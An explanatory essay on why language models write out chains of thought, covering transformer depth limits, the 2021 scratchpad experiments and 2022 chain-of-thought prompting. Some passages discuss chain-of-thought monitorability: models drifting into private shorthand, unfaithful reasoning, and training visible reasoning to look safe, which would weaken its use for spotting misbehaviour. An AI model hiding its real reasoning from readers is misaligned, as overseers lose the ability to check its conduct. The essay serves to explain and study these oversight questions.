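# Why reasoning models write out their steps, and what is lost when the computation is hidden

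## How a language model computes, and what a written step adds

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps as text before it gives an answer. Researchers call these steps the model's chain of thought (CoT), and the text that holds them a scratchpad. On a hard problem the steps can run to thousands of words, and models that write them solve problems they would otherwise fail. People can also read the steps, and Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, calls the chain of thought a useful window into a model's reasoning, though not a complete record of it. Developers adopted the practice mainly because it improves answers, which it does because of how a language model produces a single word.

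### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. A vocabulary containing every English word would be enormous, so some words are split into pieces. The University of Edinburgh's *Mathematics of LLMs 2026* (2026) gives "unhappiness" as an example.

The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each token that might come next. In an example from Argonne National Laboratory's *LLM Introduction* (2026), the text is "The cat sat on the", and "mat" gets a probability of 0.41, "floor" 0.19 and "sofa" 0.11. The software then picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this for every token the model writes.

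Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, then passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which replaces every list with a new one. First, an operation called attention brings in numbers from earlier positions in the text, so the list for "it" can draw on the list for "cat". Then a feedforward network, which does most of the arithmetic, transforms the result. Researchers call these lists activations, and people cannot read them directly. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass.

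The depth of a forward pass is the number of computing steps that must happen one after another. This is roughly the number of layers, which is how *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses the word. Recent open models have several dozen layers. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 70 and the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash has 48, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (2026). DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61, according to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026).

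### Why the depth does not change with the question

Designers fix the number of layers in a language model before training, and every token goes through the same layers. The model therefore uses as many layers to predict the next word of a nursery rhyme as it does to predict the last digit of a long multiplication. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021), which reported the original scratchpad experiments, attributes language models' failures at arithmetic at least partly to the fact that a model that must answer in one pass cannot adapt the amount of computation to the difficulty of the problem.

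A longer prompt adds no depth either. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the forward pass as a circuit that a longer input makes wider but not deeper. Each layer has more lists of numbers side by side, but the number of layers stays the same.

A thousand clerks can check a thousand separate invoices in the time one clerk takes to check one, but they cannot speed up a calculation in which each line depends on the one before. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) make the same distinction for transformers in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Transformers do a vast amount of parallel computation over a run of tokens, but only a limited amount of serial computation unless they write a chain of thought.

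The limit comes from the design that makes training fast. During training the text already exists, and no position has to wait for the finished result of the one before it, so the model can work on every position at once and engineers can spread the work over many processors. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* (2024) explains that this advantage disappears when the model is writing, because it then produces words one at a time. William Merrill, a computer scientist who worked out some of the mathematical limits with Ashish Sabharwal, told the magazine that transformers are "quite weak" when they have to answer immediately.

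### The way back down

Through attention, later positions can use the activations the model has already computed for every earlier token. But this doesn't let a long calculation continue from one position to the next without being written out.

A layer can use only the activations from the layer below it, at the same position and at earlier ones. If the computation is drawn as a grid, with tokens from left to right and layers from bottom to top, information can move only up, or up and to the right. If a 100-layer model has worked out an intermediate result by layer 80 at position 500, position 501 can use that result only from layer 81 onwards, which leaves 20 layers. The same is true at position 600, where the first 80 layers also have to run without the result. However many positions the calculation crosses, it still has only 100 layers to pass through.

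Only the token gets past the last layer. The model writes it, the software feeds it back into the first layer, and all 100 layers can then work on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes the chain of thought as a transformer's working memory and as the only route from later layers to earlier ones.

A written token carries much less information than the model's activations can hold. In Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, the activations at one position of one layer consist of 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits. The token is one choice from a vocabulary of 262,144, or 18 bits, about a thousandth as much. Later positions can still use the rest of the information in the activations, but only at the same layer or above.

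In practice, the software stores earlier activations in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) points out that this cache adds no information beyond the tokens, because running the model afresh on the same tokens produces the same activations.

All of this applies to the standard transformer. Designs with recurrent depth run the same layers several times per token, and some of them also let early layers use late activations from previous tokens. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) argues that these models can pass late results back to early layers without writing them out.

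### Layers times tokens

A model with 100 layers that answers immediately can perform about 100 steps in sequence between the question and the answer. If it first writes 1,000 tokens, it runs through its layers once for each token, and each pass takes the previous token as new input. The longest possible sequence then grows to about 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 steps.

That figure is an upper limit. Many tokens in a chain of thought are words like "so" and "the", and the useful sequence is probably much shorter. A shallow model also can't always make up for missing layers by writing just a few more tokens. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves this for a task made of *k* lookups, each of which gives the place to look next. To solve it, a one-layer model has to write at least *k* tokens or be extremely wide.

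A layer is also a rough unit. It isn't obvious whether a small rescaling operation should count as a layer, and an attention layer does more in sequence than a plain multiplication does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore count elementary operations on at most two numbers at a time. Adding four numbers then takes two rounds, since two pairs can be added at the same time, and adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* rounds. By this count, a forward pass is at most 4,490 operations deep in Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 in Gemma 3 27B. Sheffield and colleagues let each operation do more and get 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, or about 75 for each of its 26 layers. The choice of unit changes the measured depth of a single pass a lot, but with either unit, writing 1,000 tokens multiplies that depth by about 1,000.

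Across open models, the finer count closely tracks the number of layers, with a few exceptions. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, two rescaling routines in each layer together account for 12,200 operations, though each handles only 16 numbers. Sheffield and colleagues call that a flaw in their definition. They take the extra depth of Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, more seriously because it comes from a different way of passing information between tokens.

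Depth has grown slowly. If past trends in open models and training compute continue, Sheffield and colleagues expect it to grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take more than a decade. A model can get the same increase in sequential steps today by writing ten times as much text, and developers have mostly chosen this approach.

### Addition in the head and on paper

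People have a similar limit. Most can add 29 and 57 in their heads, but hardly anyone can add two twenty-digit numbers that way. Most people can add them with pencil and paper, one column at a time, because the paper holds the carry and the digits already worked out.

Nye and colleagues wrote out this procedure as text for their models to learn from. For 29 + 57 the scratchpad first records that 9 plus 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 plus 5 plus the carried 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86. Each line asks for one small sum, and a longer problem merely needs more lines: two twenty-digit numbers take twice as many as two ten-digit numbers. (It is the column method that makes addition serial. A circuit can work out the carries in parallel and add long numbers in a few rounds, so the example illustrates the value of paper and doesn't mark a hard limit for transformers.)

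The comparison fails because a person who adds on paper also remembers the plan and the last few lines. Levy and colleagues offer a stricter version, in which someone has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word to the board each time. The board is then the person's only lasting memory. They would probably write down results without the mental arithmetic behind them, and might well start using abbreviations or a private code.

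### Visible, legible and faithful

A stranger who read that whiteboard could easily misunderstand it, and accounts of reasoning models tend to skip over this risk. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts*, says that existing models write ideas in English in a scratchpad, and that this helps humans follow their thinking. Humans can probably follow the English text, but they may not be following the computation.

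Developers can read their models' reasoning but need not show it to users. Korbak and colleagues considered whether developers should show it and made no recommendation. Users who saw the reasoning could report problems in it. But a company whose customers read the reasoning has a reason to train it to look safe, which might make it less useful for spotting misbehaviour.

Text is legible if a human, or a weaker model, can follow it. A developer may have every token of a chain of thought and still understand little of it if the model has drifted into its own shorthand. The count of layers and tokens doesn't rule this out. He and colleagues state that their theorems don't require a readable chain, and the measure that Sheffield and colleagues propose gives a model the same depth whether its chain of thought is clean English or has become garbled in training. Korbak and colleagues do expect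 legible text, because models first learn from human writing and so tend to use words roughly as people do.

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Levy and colleagues use a toy program to show that readable output can easily be unfaithful. The program computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and it works out each new number from the ones it has already written. If the program adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 from every number it reads, it produces 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and works just as well, but a reader who doesn't know about the change will misread every number. Another variant computes two numbers at a time and writes only the second.

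Written steps can fail in a simpler way on easy problems. A model may be able to compute a sum like 29 + 57 in a single forward pass, in which case its activations could already contain 86 before it writes the first carry. The answer would then not depend on the written working, even though the working would be correct and easy to follow.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Levy and colleagues conclude from a range of experiments that the text is not a faithful explanation of the computation. In the 2025 talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak argues that this case is sometimes overstated because researchers focus too much on tasks that models can do without written steps. The depth argument partly supports this reply. A calculation that needs 10,000 sequential steps cannot fit into one pass of 100 layers, so some intermediate results have to go through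 the text. But the words may not play the same role in the computation as they do in English, and up to 100 steps between one token and the next still go unwritten.

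## 2014–2021: Choosing written steps over new architectures

In 2021 the best language models could write short computer programs, but they usually couldn't work out what those programs would print. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) measured both skills in Google models with up to 137 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The largest model solved 59.6% of 974 short programming problems simple enough for a beginner, counting a problem as solved if any of 80 attempts passed three tests. Given a correct program and an input, the same model predicted the output correctly 16.4% of the time.

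Extra information in the prompt helped, though accuracy never reached 29%. The model got 27.2% right when given two example inputs and outputs without the code, and adding the code raised this only to 28.8%. Austin and colleagues concluded that the model was in some sense not reading the code. It seems to have guessed the pattern from the examples.

Long addition caused similar trouble. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), struggled with sums of more than three digits. Part of the difficulty is the order in which people write numbers. For example, 4,567 + 5,432 is 9,999, but 4,567 + 5,433 is 10,000, so a change in the last digit of the question can change the first digit of the answer. A model that writes the answer from left to right has to work out every carry before it writes the first digit.

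*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) tested this on a tiny model and three-digit sums. When the researchers reversed the answers so that the ones digit came first, the model learned to add perfectly from about 2,500 examples. With answers in the usual order, it stayed inaccurate even with many more examples. In the reversed format, each new digit depends only on its own column and the carry from the column before, and the model can recover the carry from the digits already written.

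### Networks that compute for longer

Researchers had been trying to teach neural networks this kind of procedure for years, mostly by changing the network. They started with the recurrent network, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a fixed-size internal state from each symbol to the next. Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, trained a small one to read programs character by character and produce their output. One of their programs starts from 8,584, adds 920 eight times, adds 1,500 and then 7,567, and prints 25,011. They used only programs that can be evaluated in a single reading with a fixed amount of memory, because the network could do no more. The network reached 99% accuracy on adding two nine-digit numbers, but this overstates its ability, because the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits each time it predicted the next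 one, so a wrong digit could not affect later predictions.

The fixed-size state was an obvious bottleneck. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, attached an external memory of 128 slots, each holding 20 numbers. An ordinary computer reads one slot at a time, but a neural network learns through many small adjustments, and a hard choice between slot 7 and slot 8 leaves nothing to adjust gradually. Their network therefore reads a weighted average of all the slots:

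r = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + … + w₁₂₈M₁₂₈

Here M₁ to M₁₂₈ are the contents of the slots, and the weights w add up to 1. The network writes in a similar way, partly erasing each slot in proportion to its weight and then adding new numbers. With training, it can put nearly all the weight on one slot, so the memory behaves much like a computer's.

The network learned to copy sequences of up to 20 random items and could then copy much longer ones, while a recurrent network without the memory broke down soon after 20. At length 120, the network with memory wrote one item twice, which left everything after that point one place late. The averaging can also blur the network's focus. If the network moves its focus by one slot but a tenth of the weight leaks to either side, the blur grows with every move. Graves and colleagues added a sharpening step to counteract this.

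A larger memory doesn't give a network more time to think about any one input. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, added an extra output called a halting unit, which produces a number between 0 and 1 after each internal step. The network keeps working on the same input until these numbers add up to at least 0.99, and then it averages the results of its steps, using the numbers as weights. Left alone, such a network would take as many steps as it could, because extra computation tends to reduce its errors. Graves therefore trained it to minimise

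error + τ × time taken,

where τ sets the price of a step. Results were sensitive to τ, and there was no principled way to choose it.

The method worked very well on artificial problems. One task was to decide whether a list of 64 values contained an odd number of ones. A network that couldn't take extra steps was wrong almost 40% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Networks with a small penalty per step were wrong less than 5% of the time. On running totals of numbers with up to five digits, the networks made no errors at any penalty tried, and the most efficient ones took about one more step for each extra digit, as in column addition. On Wikipedia text, extra steps hardly improved the prediction of the next character.

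*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) brought variable computing time to the transformer. It replaced the stack of different layers with a single block that runs repeatedly, and gave every position in the text its own halting unit, so the depth of a pass was no longer fixed. On questions about short stories, the model averaged 2.3 steps per position when the answer depended on one fact, 3.1 when it depended on two and 3.8 when it depended on three.

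Long addition remained mostly unsolved. When trained on sequences of 40 symbols and tested on sequences of 400, the Universal Transformer got 34% of the characters right but only 2% of the complete sums. A standard transformer got 7% of the characters right and none of the complete sums.

All these designs required building and training a new kind of network, and their intermediate results were activations. Researchers could sometimes understand these. Graves and colleagues plotted which memory slots their network used while copying, and worked out its procedure well enough to write it as a dozen lines of pseudocode. But they had to do this by hand, and the task was simple enough that a programmer could have guessed the procedure. Looped layers returned in much larger models from 2024, after several years in which developers mostly used text for intermediate steps.

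### Steps that people had written

Some researchers had meanwhile begun to train networks on the steps of a calculation as well as its answer. In *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, Reed and de Freitas (2015) taught a network school addition on what they called a scratch pad, a grid with one row for each of the two numbers, one for the carries and one for the answer, and a pointer in each row. The network learned from complete records of the procedure, with commands such as "write 1 in the carry row" and "move the pointer left", and it added ten-digit numbers without error. A person can easily follow such a record, but the grid and its pointers were built for addition, and sorting needed a different setup.

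Solution steps can be written in ordinary language without any special setup. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a written explanation of the solution, which they called a rationale. About a third came from practice material for exams such as the GMAT, and crowdworkers wrote the rest. One problem is to find the chance of drawing two kings from a pack of 52 cards. Its rationale gives 1,326 possible pairs of cards and 6 pairs of kings, then divides 6 by 1,326 to get 1/221, which is option C.

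Their model had to produce the rationale before it chose an option. It wrote the rationale by generating a small program in which some instructions wrote a word and others did arithmetic with built-in operations. It chose correctly 36.4% of the time, while standard models then scored 20% to 21%, about the same as guessing among five options. Most of the problems it solved needed only one or two operations. The written steps helped mainly during training, when the model had to discover which instructions led from a question to its answer. Without a rationale to narrow the search, it failed to learn the task.

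Ling and colleagues compared these rationales to the working that examiners require from students, and called them "more faithful" than explanations a model produces after choosing an answer. The order matters because a model can't use an explanation it hasn't written yet. But their model could still keep some intermediate values in memory without writing them in the rationale.

By 2021 researchers could get similar behaviour from a general language model. *Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration* (2021) describes training one on long division, written out as a sequence of small actions such as looking at a digit or writing one. The demonstrations also included text that corresponded to no action. For example, a word like "smaller" might appear just before a symbol that depended on which of two numbers was smaller. Writing the comparison first made that symbol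 much easier to predict.

### The scratchpad for 29 + 57

*Show Your Work*, which Nye and colleagues published later that year, applied this approach to several kinds of problem and gave the term "scratchpad" its current meaning. They kept the ordinary transformer and changed only the text it learned from. Each training example contained a question, then the intermediate steps between a pair of markers, then the answer. In tests, the model received only the question and had to write the steps and the answer.

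For 29 + 57, the model learns to write four lines before the answer. A comma separates the columns still to be added from the digits already finished, and "C" stands for the carry. Spaces separate the digits so that each is its own token.

| Line in the scratchpad | What it records |
|---|---|
| 2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0 | The whole problem, with no digits finished and nothing carried |
| 2 + 5 , 6 C: 1 | 9 + 7 is 16, so 6 is finished and 1 is carried; the 9 and the 7 are gone |
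| , 8 6 C: 0 | 2 + 5 + 1 is 8, so both columns are finished and nothing is carried |
| 0 8 6 | The last carry, 0, goes in front of the finished digits |

After the closing marker the model writes 8 6.

Each line contains everything the model needs to write the next one, so someone who saw only the second line could finish the sum without knowing that it began as 29 + 57. The format still leaves some arithmetic unwritten, but in steps small enough for a model to learn reliably. For example, the model has to work out 9 + 7 = 16 in its activations and writes only the 6 and the 1.

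### Four reasons for writing the steps down

Nye and colleagues gave four reasons why a scratchpad should help. One was that computing time can adapt to the problem, since a longer sum gets more lines. Graves and Dehghani had built halting units to get the same flexibility. A model with a scratchpad stops when it writes the closing marker, which it predicts like any other token.

The scratchpad also serves as memory outside the activations, so the model doesn't have to preserve every carry internally.

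Another reason to write out steps is that it can stop small errors from building up. Suppose a network stores a carry of 1 as an activation, and each step weakens it by 5%. After 20 steps only about 0.36 is left, and the network may no longer be able to tell it from 0. A written carry must be a discrete token, so each step in effect rounds it back to exactly 1. Nye and colleagues gave Neural Turing Machines as an example of a design in which such errors can compound. Their experiments don't isolate this benefit, and rounding can't help when the model picks the wrong token. If a model gets each token right 99.9% of the time, it will write a 500-token scratchpad without a mistake only about 61% of the time.

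Finally, people can read the scratchpad to find errors. The researchers looked for common mistakes in their models' scratchpads and changed the format to prevent them. They describe no other use for being able to read the text, such as checking whether a model is behaving properly. There was little reason to check this in models that added numbers and traced short programs.

This approach won in large part because the scratchpad also provides supervision, showing the model what to do with the extra computation. A network with a halting unit trains only on questions and answers, so it has to find useful intermediate results by itself. Because the scratchpad is ordinary text, a transformer can train on all of its steps in parallel, whereas a looped network has to finish each round before it starts the next. Developers could also use the method immediately on the large models they already had.

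### What the experiments found

For addition, the researchers fine-tuned models with between 2 million and 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of numbers with one to eight digits. Models that answered directly failed at every size, but models with a scratchpad learned the task once they were large enough. On sums of numbers with nine and ten digits, the direct models failed completely, while the scratchpad models improved steadily with size.

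The scratchpad models had also received more information in training, since their examples showed every carry. To check whether this explained the result, Nye and colleagues then trained some of them to answer directly. These models did no better than ones trained without scratchpads. So the benefit came from writing the steps while answering, and the models hadn't learned the procedure in a form they could use without writing out the steps.

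In Dehghani and colleagues' experiments, a standard transformer added numbers of up to five digits perfectly with no written steps, and the tiny model that wrote its answers backwards needed no scratchpad either. The evidence above therefore doesn't prove that transformers need written steps to add long numbers. Column addition written from right to left is easier to learn than working out all the carries at once, which probably explains much of the gap.

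Written steps also don't guarantee that a model learns addition in general. *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022) describes a model trained on finely divided steps for sums of one to five digits. Its accuracy was close to 100% on those lengths and 0% on longer ones, the same as without the steps. The likely cause was how the model kept track of positions in the text. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) studies this kind of failure in models trained on two-digit sums. It tests them separately on problems like 049 + 007, where only the layout is new, and on true three-digit sums.

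Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied addition in three successive versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model released with its intermediate training stages. A simple classifier could read the carries from the activations about equally well in the earliest version and in the last, which had been through reinforcement learning (training by reward). Written steps clearly improved accuracy only in the last version, by 6.2 percentage points, though the difference between its gain and the earliest version's was not statistically significant. When Dalton gave each version's written steps to the others, those from the last version helped all three. All three versions could use good steps about equally well, so reinforcement learning seems to have made the model better at writing them.

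A carry can be in the activations and in the written steps at the same time, and it is hard to tell which copy the model uses. Dalton tried to change the internal carry to see whether the answer would change to match. The best method produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of cases. The model may not use the information that the classifier found, or it may store the carry in a form too scattered for the method to alter.

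### Polynomials

The next task in *Show Your Work* was to evaluate polynomials such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. The scratchpad has a line for each term (−7, 7 and 5) and then the total, 5. Each step covers more computation than in addition, since the model must compute a power and a multiplication before it writes each term's line.

Nye and colleagues tried this in two ways. First, they gave the 137-billion-parameter model a prompt with four worked examples and no further training. This approach, called few-shot prompting, became the usual way to get written steps in 2022. Accuracy rose from 8.8% with direct answers to 20.1% with a scratchpad. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 polynomials, and the scratchpad raised its accuracy from 31.8% to 50.7%. The smaller model did better with direct answers than the larger one did with a scratchpad, so training on polynomials mattered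 more for this task than writing the steps.

### Running Python programs

Somebody has to design one format for writing out the steps of addition and another for polynomials, but Python programs don't need this because a computer can run any program and record a trace. The trace lists each line of code as it runs and the value of every variable afterwards. If a function that doubles its input twice is called on 6, the trace shows the variable v0 going from 6 to 12 to 24 while a counter falls from 2 to 0.

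On simple artificial programs, the scratchpad raised accuracy from 20% to 41.5% after training, and from 11% to 26.5% with few-shot prompting. The few-shot score was at first close to zero because the scoring software looked for the final value under the name "output", while the model kept labeling it v0. The researchers noticed the mismatch and changed the scoring rule.

They then tested the model on the problems on which the Google models had done badly. They used only the 212 of the 500 test problems whose traces fitted into the 512 tokens the model could write, so the results apply to programs with short traces. A problem counted as solved if the model predicted the right output for all three inputs.

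| Training data | Direct answer | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| 374 original problems | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| With about 17,000 programs written by the model | 5.1% | 17.3% |
| With those and 9 million single lines of code | not reported | 23.4% |
| With those 17,000 programs and 670,904 traces of programs people had submitted to coding sites | not reported | 25.2% |
| With all of these | not reported | 26.6% |

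With little data, the scratchpad did worse than direct answers, solving about 11 problems against 22. A trace is much longer than an answer, and the model had to learn the format as well as the task. The scoring rule also counted against the scratchpad, because a problem counted as solved only if the model was right on all three of its inputs. The scratchpad was right on slightly more individual inputs (24.6% against 22.0%), but it was right on all three less often.

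To get more data, the researchers had the model write 80 programs for each of the 374 problems, ran them all and discarded those that crashed. Many of the remaining programs didn't solve their problem, but a wrong program still has a correct trace, so it is just as useful for learning how code runs. This data more than tripled the scratchpad's score and halved the score for direct answers. The best scratchpad score was 26.6%, well above the best direct score of 10.3%, though the comparison isn't quite even because Nye and colleagues report no direct-answer model trained on the two largest datasets. The model with the best score also became worse at writing programs, solving 54% of the problems, down from 62% before this training.

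A computer can produce the true trace, so the researchers could check the model's steps as well as its answer. The best model gave the right output for 46.0% of individual inputs but a fully correct trace for only 41.9%, so about one in eleven of its correct answers came with a faulty trace. The model trained on only 374 problems scored 24.6% and 6.7%, which means nearly three quarters of its correct answers came with a faulty trace. Some of the mistakes may have been trivial, but a right answer was poor evidence of correct steps until the model had seen many correct traces. Researchers have continued to train models this way, for example in *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025).

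### A reward for short scratchpads

Most tasks have no program that can write out the correct steps. Nye and colleagues therefore proposed that models learn to use the scratchpad without examples, through reinforcement learning. A model would earn a reward for a correct answer, but a smaller one the more scratchpad tokens it used. They hoped the skill would carry over between tasks, so that a model that had learned long addition could use it when evaluating polynomials.

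The proposal resembles Graves's earlier penalty on each internal step, which had an unintended effect. When Graves penalized the expected number of steps instead of the total, networks learned to give the late steps low probabilities, which kept the penalty low, and very large activations, so that those steps still determined the result. A penalty per token could have a similar effect, because a model can save tokens by working more efficiently, by abbreviating, or by doing more of the calculation in its activations. The scratchpads of 2021 were readable because people had designed the format and the models had learned to copy it. The proposed reward depended on the answer and the length, so it would have given a model no reason to keep its steps readable.

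## 2022: Asking models to think step by step

In 2021 Nye and colleagues improved a large model's answers on polynomials by putting a few worked examples in its prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues did the same with problems in everyday English, and the gains were much larger. They wrote out solutions to eight arithmetic problems, put these in front of each new question and let the model continue the text, without training it. They called such a solution a chain of thought.

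In one of the eight examples, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. An ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought prompt first shows that the two cans hold 6 balls, and then that 5 plus 6 is 11. The model was then asked about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. With the ordinary prompt, it answered 27. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it subtracted 20 from 23 to get 3, added 6, and answered 9.

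The method did not need a special format for each kind of problem. The researchers used the same eight examples for four sets of arithmetic problems, and examples written by two other members of the team worked at least as well on the hardest set. The wording could still matter on other tasks. Two of the researchers failed to write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that let the model do it perfectly.

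### GSM8K and the size of the model

The hardest set was GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems that take several steps. Current models have long since solved it, but in early 2022 the record was 55%. The record holder was a version of GPT-3 that had trained on such problems and used a second model to check its solutions. Wei and colleagues tested several families of models, with these results for the percentage of problems solved:

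| Model | Parameters | Answer only | Steps, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM (Google) | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Codex (OpenAI, trained on code) | not given | 19.7 | 63.1 |

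Small models did slightly worse when they wrote steps, because the steps were fluent but made no sense. The gains were large only in models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. The jump within the GPT-3 family probably overstates the effect of size, since the largest version had also trained on newer data than the smaller ones. The PaLM results are a better test of size, and they show the same trend.

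To see how increasing the model's size had helped, the researchers read 45 of the wrong solutions from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. The model had misunderstood the problem in 20 of them and left out a step in 18. When asked how many 6-inch pieces could be cut from a 4-foot wire, it multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The largest PaLM converted 4 feet to 48 inches and got 8. It also corrected many of the other mistakes.

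Writing out steps helped most on problems that needed several steps. On a set of one-step problems, the largest PaLM model scored 94.1% with or without a chain of thought. On MultiArith, where each problem takes more than one step, a chain of thought raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

Writing out the steps may have helped because the models had rarely had to learn to do several sums silently, while their training text contained plenty of written solutions to imitate. The limit on depth is a less likely explanation. A grade-school problem needs only a handful of sums, and these models had dozens of layers, so there was probably room to do the work in one pass.

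The method did less well on the algebra problems that Ling and colleagues had collected in 2017. Writing out steps raised the largest PaLM model's score from 25.2% to 35.8%, about what Ling's purpose-built model had scored five years earlier.

### An equation, a row of dots, and steps that come too late

Wei and colleagues then ran ablations, changing the prompt to remove one possible benefit of a chain of thought at a time. The table gives the scores of the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA on GSM8K, on an easier set of word problems called ASDiv, and on questions about whether a coin still shows heads after some people flip it and others don't.

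| What the model writes | GSM8K | ASDiv | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 40.1% | 49.0% |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3% | 46.6% | 99.6% |
| An equation, then answer | 5.4% | 45.9% | not tested |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 39.4% | 50.7% |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1% | 38.6% | 50.2% |

Wei and colleagues tested whether a chain of thought helps only because it leads the model to write down the right equation. Writing the equation alone produced nearly all of the gain on ASDiv but none on GSM8K. They concluded that the GSM8K questions were too complicated to turn into an equation in one step.

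In the paper's example, a boy scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a table tennis session and 25% more in the next 20. The model wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, taking a quarter of the minutes instead of the points, and gave the answer as 6. That expression happens to equal 9, the correct answer, so the model also got the arithmetic wrong. With a full chain of thought, it first found the boy's score in the second period, 5 points, and then his total, 9.

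This comparison changes two things at once, because an equation has neither sentences nor intermediate results. Another of the team's experiments, which rewrote the examples in a terse style close to a list of small sums with labels, helps to separate them. With these examples, LaMDA solved 11.1% of GSM8K, which is less than with full sentences but well above 6.5%. On the three easier sets, it did slightly better with the terse style. The intermediate results seem to matter more than the prose around them.

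The researchers also tested whether the model benefits simply from more computation, since each token it writes requires another forward pass. They had it write one dot for each character of the equation that would solve the problem. Scores stayed about the same. One would expect this of a transformer, because a dot is the same token whatever the model has worked out, so it carries no result back to the first layer. Dots allow more parallel computation but not a longer sequence of steps.

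The test was also rather weak. An equation usually has far fewer characters than a written solution has words and symbols, so the dots gave the model less extra computation than a real chain of thought would. Nothing in the model's training would have taught it to compute while writing dots, either. In 2023 and 2024, researchers studied whether models can be trained to use such filler tokens.

The last row of the table shows a test of whether worked solutions in the prompt help only by reminding the model of relevant knowledge. The prompt contained the same solutions, but each came after its answer, and the benefit disappeared. The steps helped only when the model wrote them before the answer.

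So on these problems the answer depends on informative text that comes before it. The ablations don't establish that the model uses the text the way an English reader would. Levy and colleagues' toy program with the disguised numbers would have produced the same pattern of results, because it needs its earlier numbers and can't get them from dots or from text it hasn't written yet.

Wei and colleagues also read 50 of LaMDA's solutions that ended in the right answer. All but two were logically and mathematically sound by the main text's count, or all but one by the appendix's. That is a better record than the Python traces of 2021. Wei and colleagues pointed out that it is hard to reach the right number by luck, and that bad reasoning would more often lead to a correct answer in multiple-choice questions. They checked whether the working was valid, but not whether the model had used it to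 reach its answer.

### One sentence instead of eight examples

Even the examples turned out to be optional. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added only the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question. Once the model had written its reasoning, they appended a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" and ran it again to get a final answer. These are the scores of the largest GPT-3 model:

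| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with written steps | 93.0% | 48.7% |

The largest PaLM model showed similar gains, from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. In both models, one sentence produced most of the improvement that worked examples did. The models must already have been able to write solutions in steps, and the examples mostly prompted them to do so.

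Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on MultiArith. The word "First," gave 77.3%, and asking the model to think like a detective step by step gave 70.3%. "Let's think" gave only 57.5%. Phrases that didn't invite reasoning left the score near the 17.7% baseline or lowered it. "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%. Reynolds and McDonell had proposed a similar instruction in 2021, to solve the problem by splitting it into steps, but hadn't measured its effect across tasks. Their instruction gave 72.2% on MultiArith.

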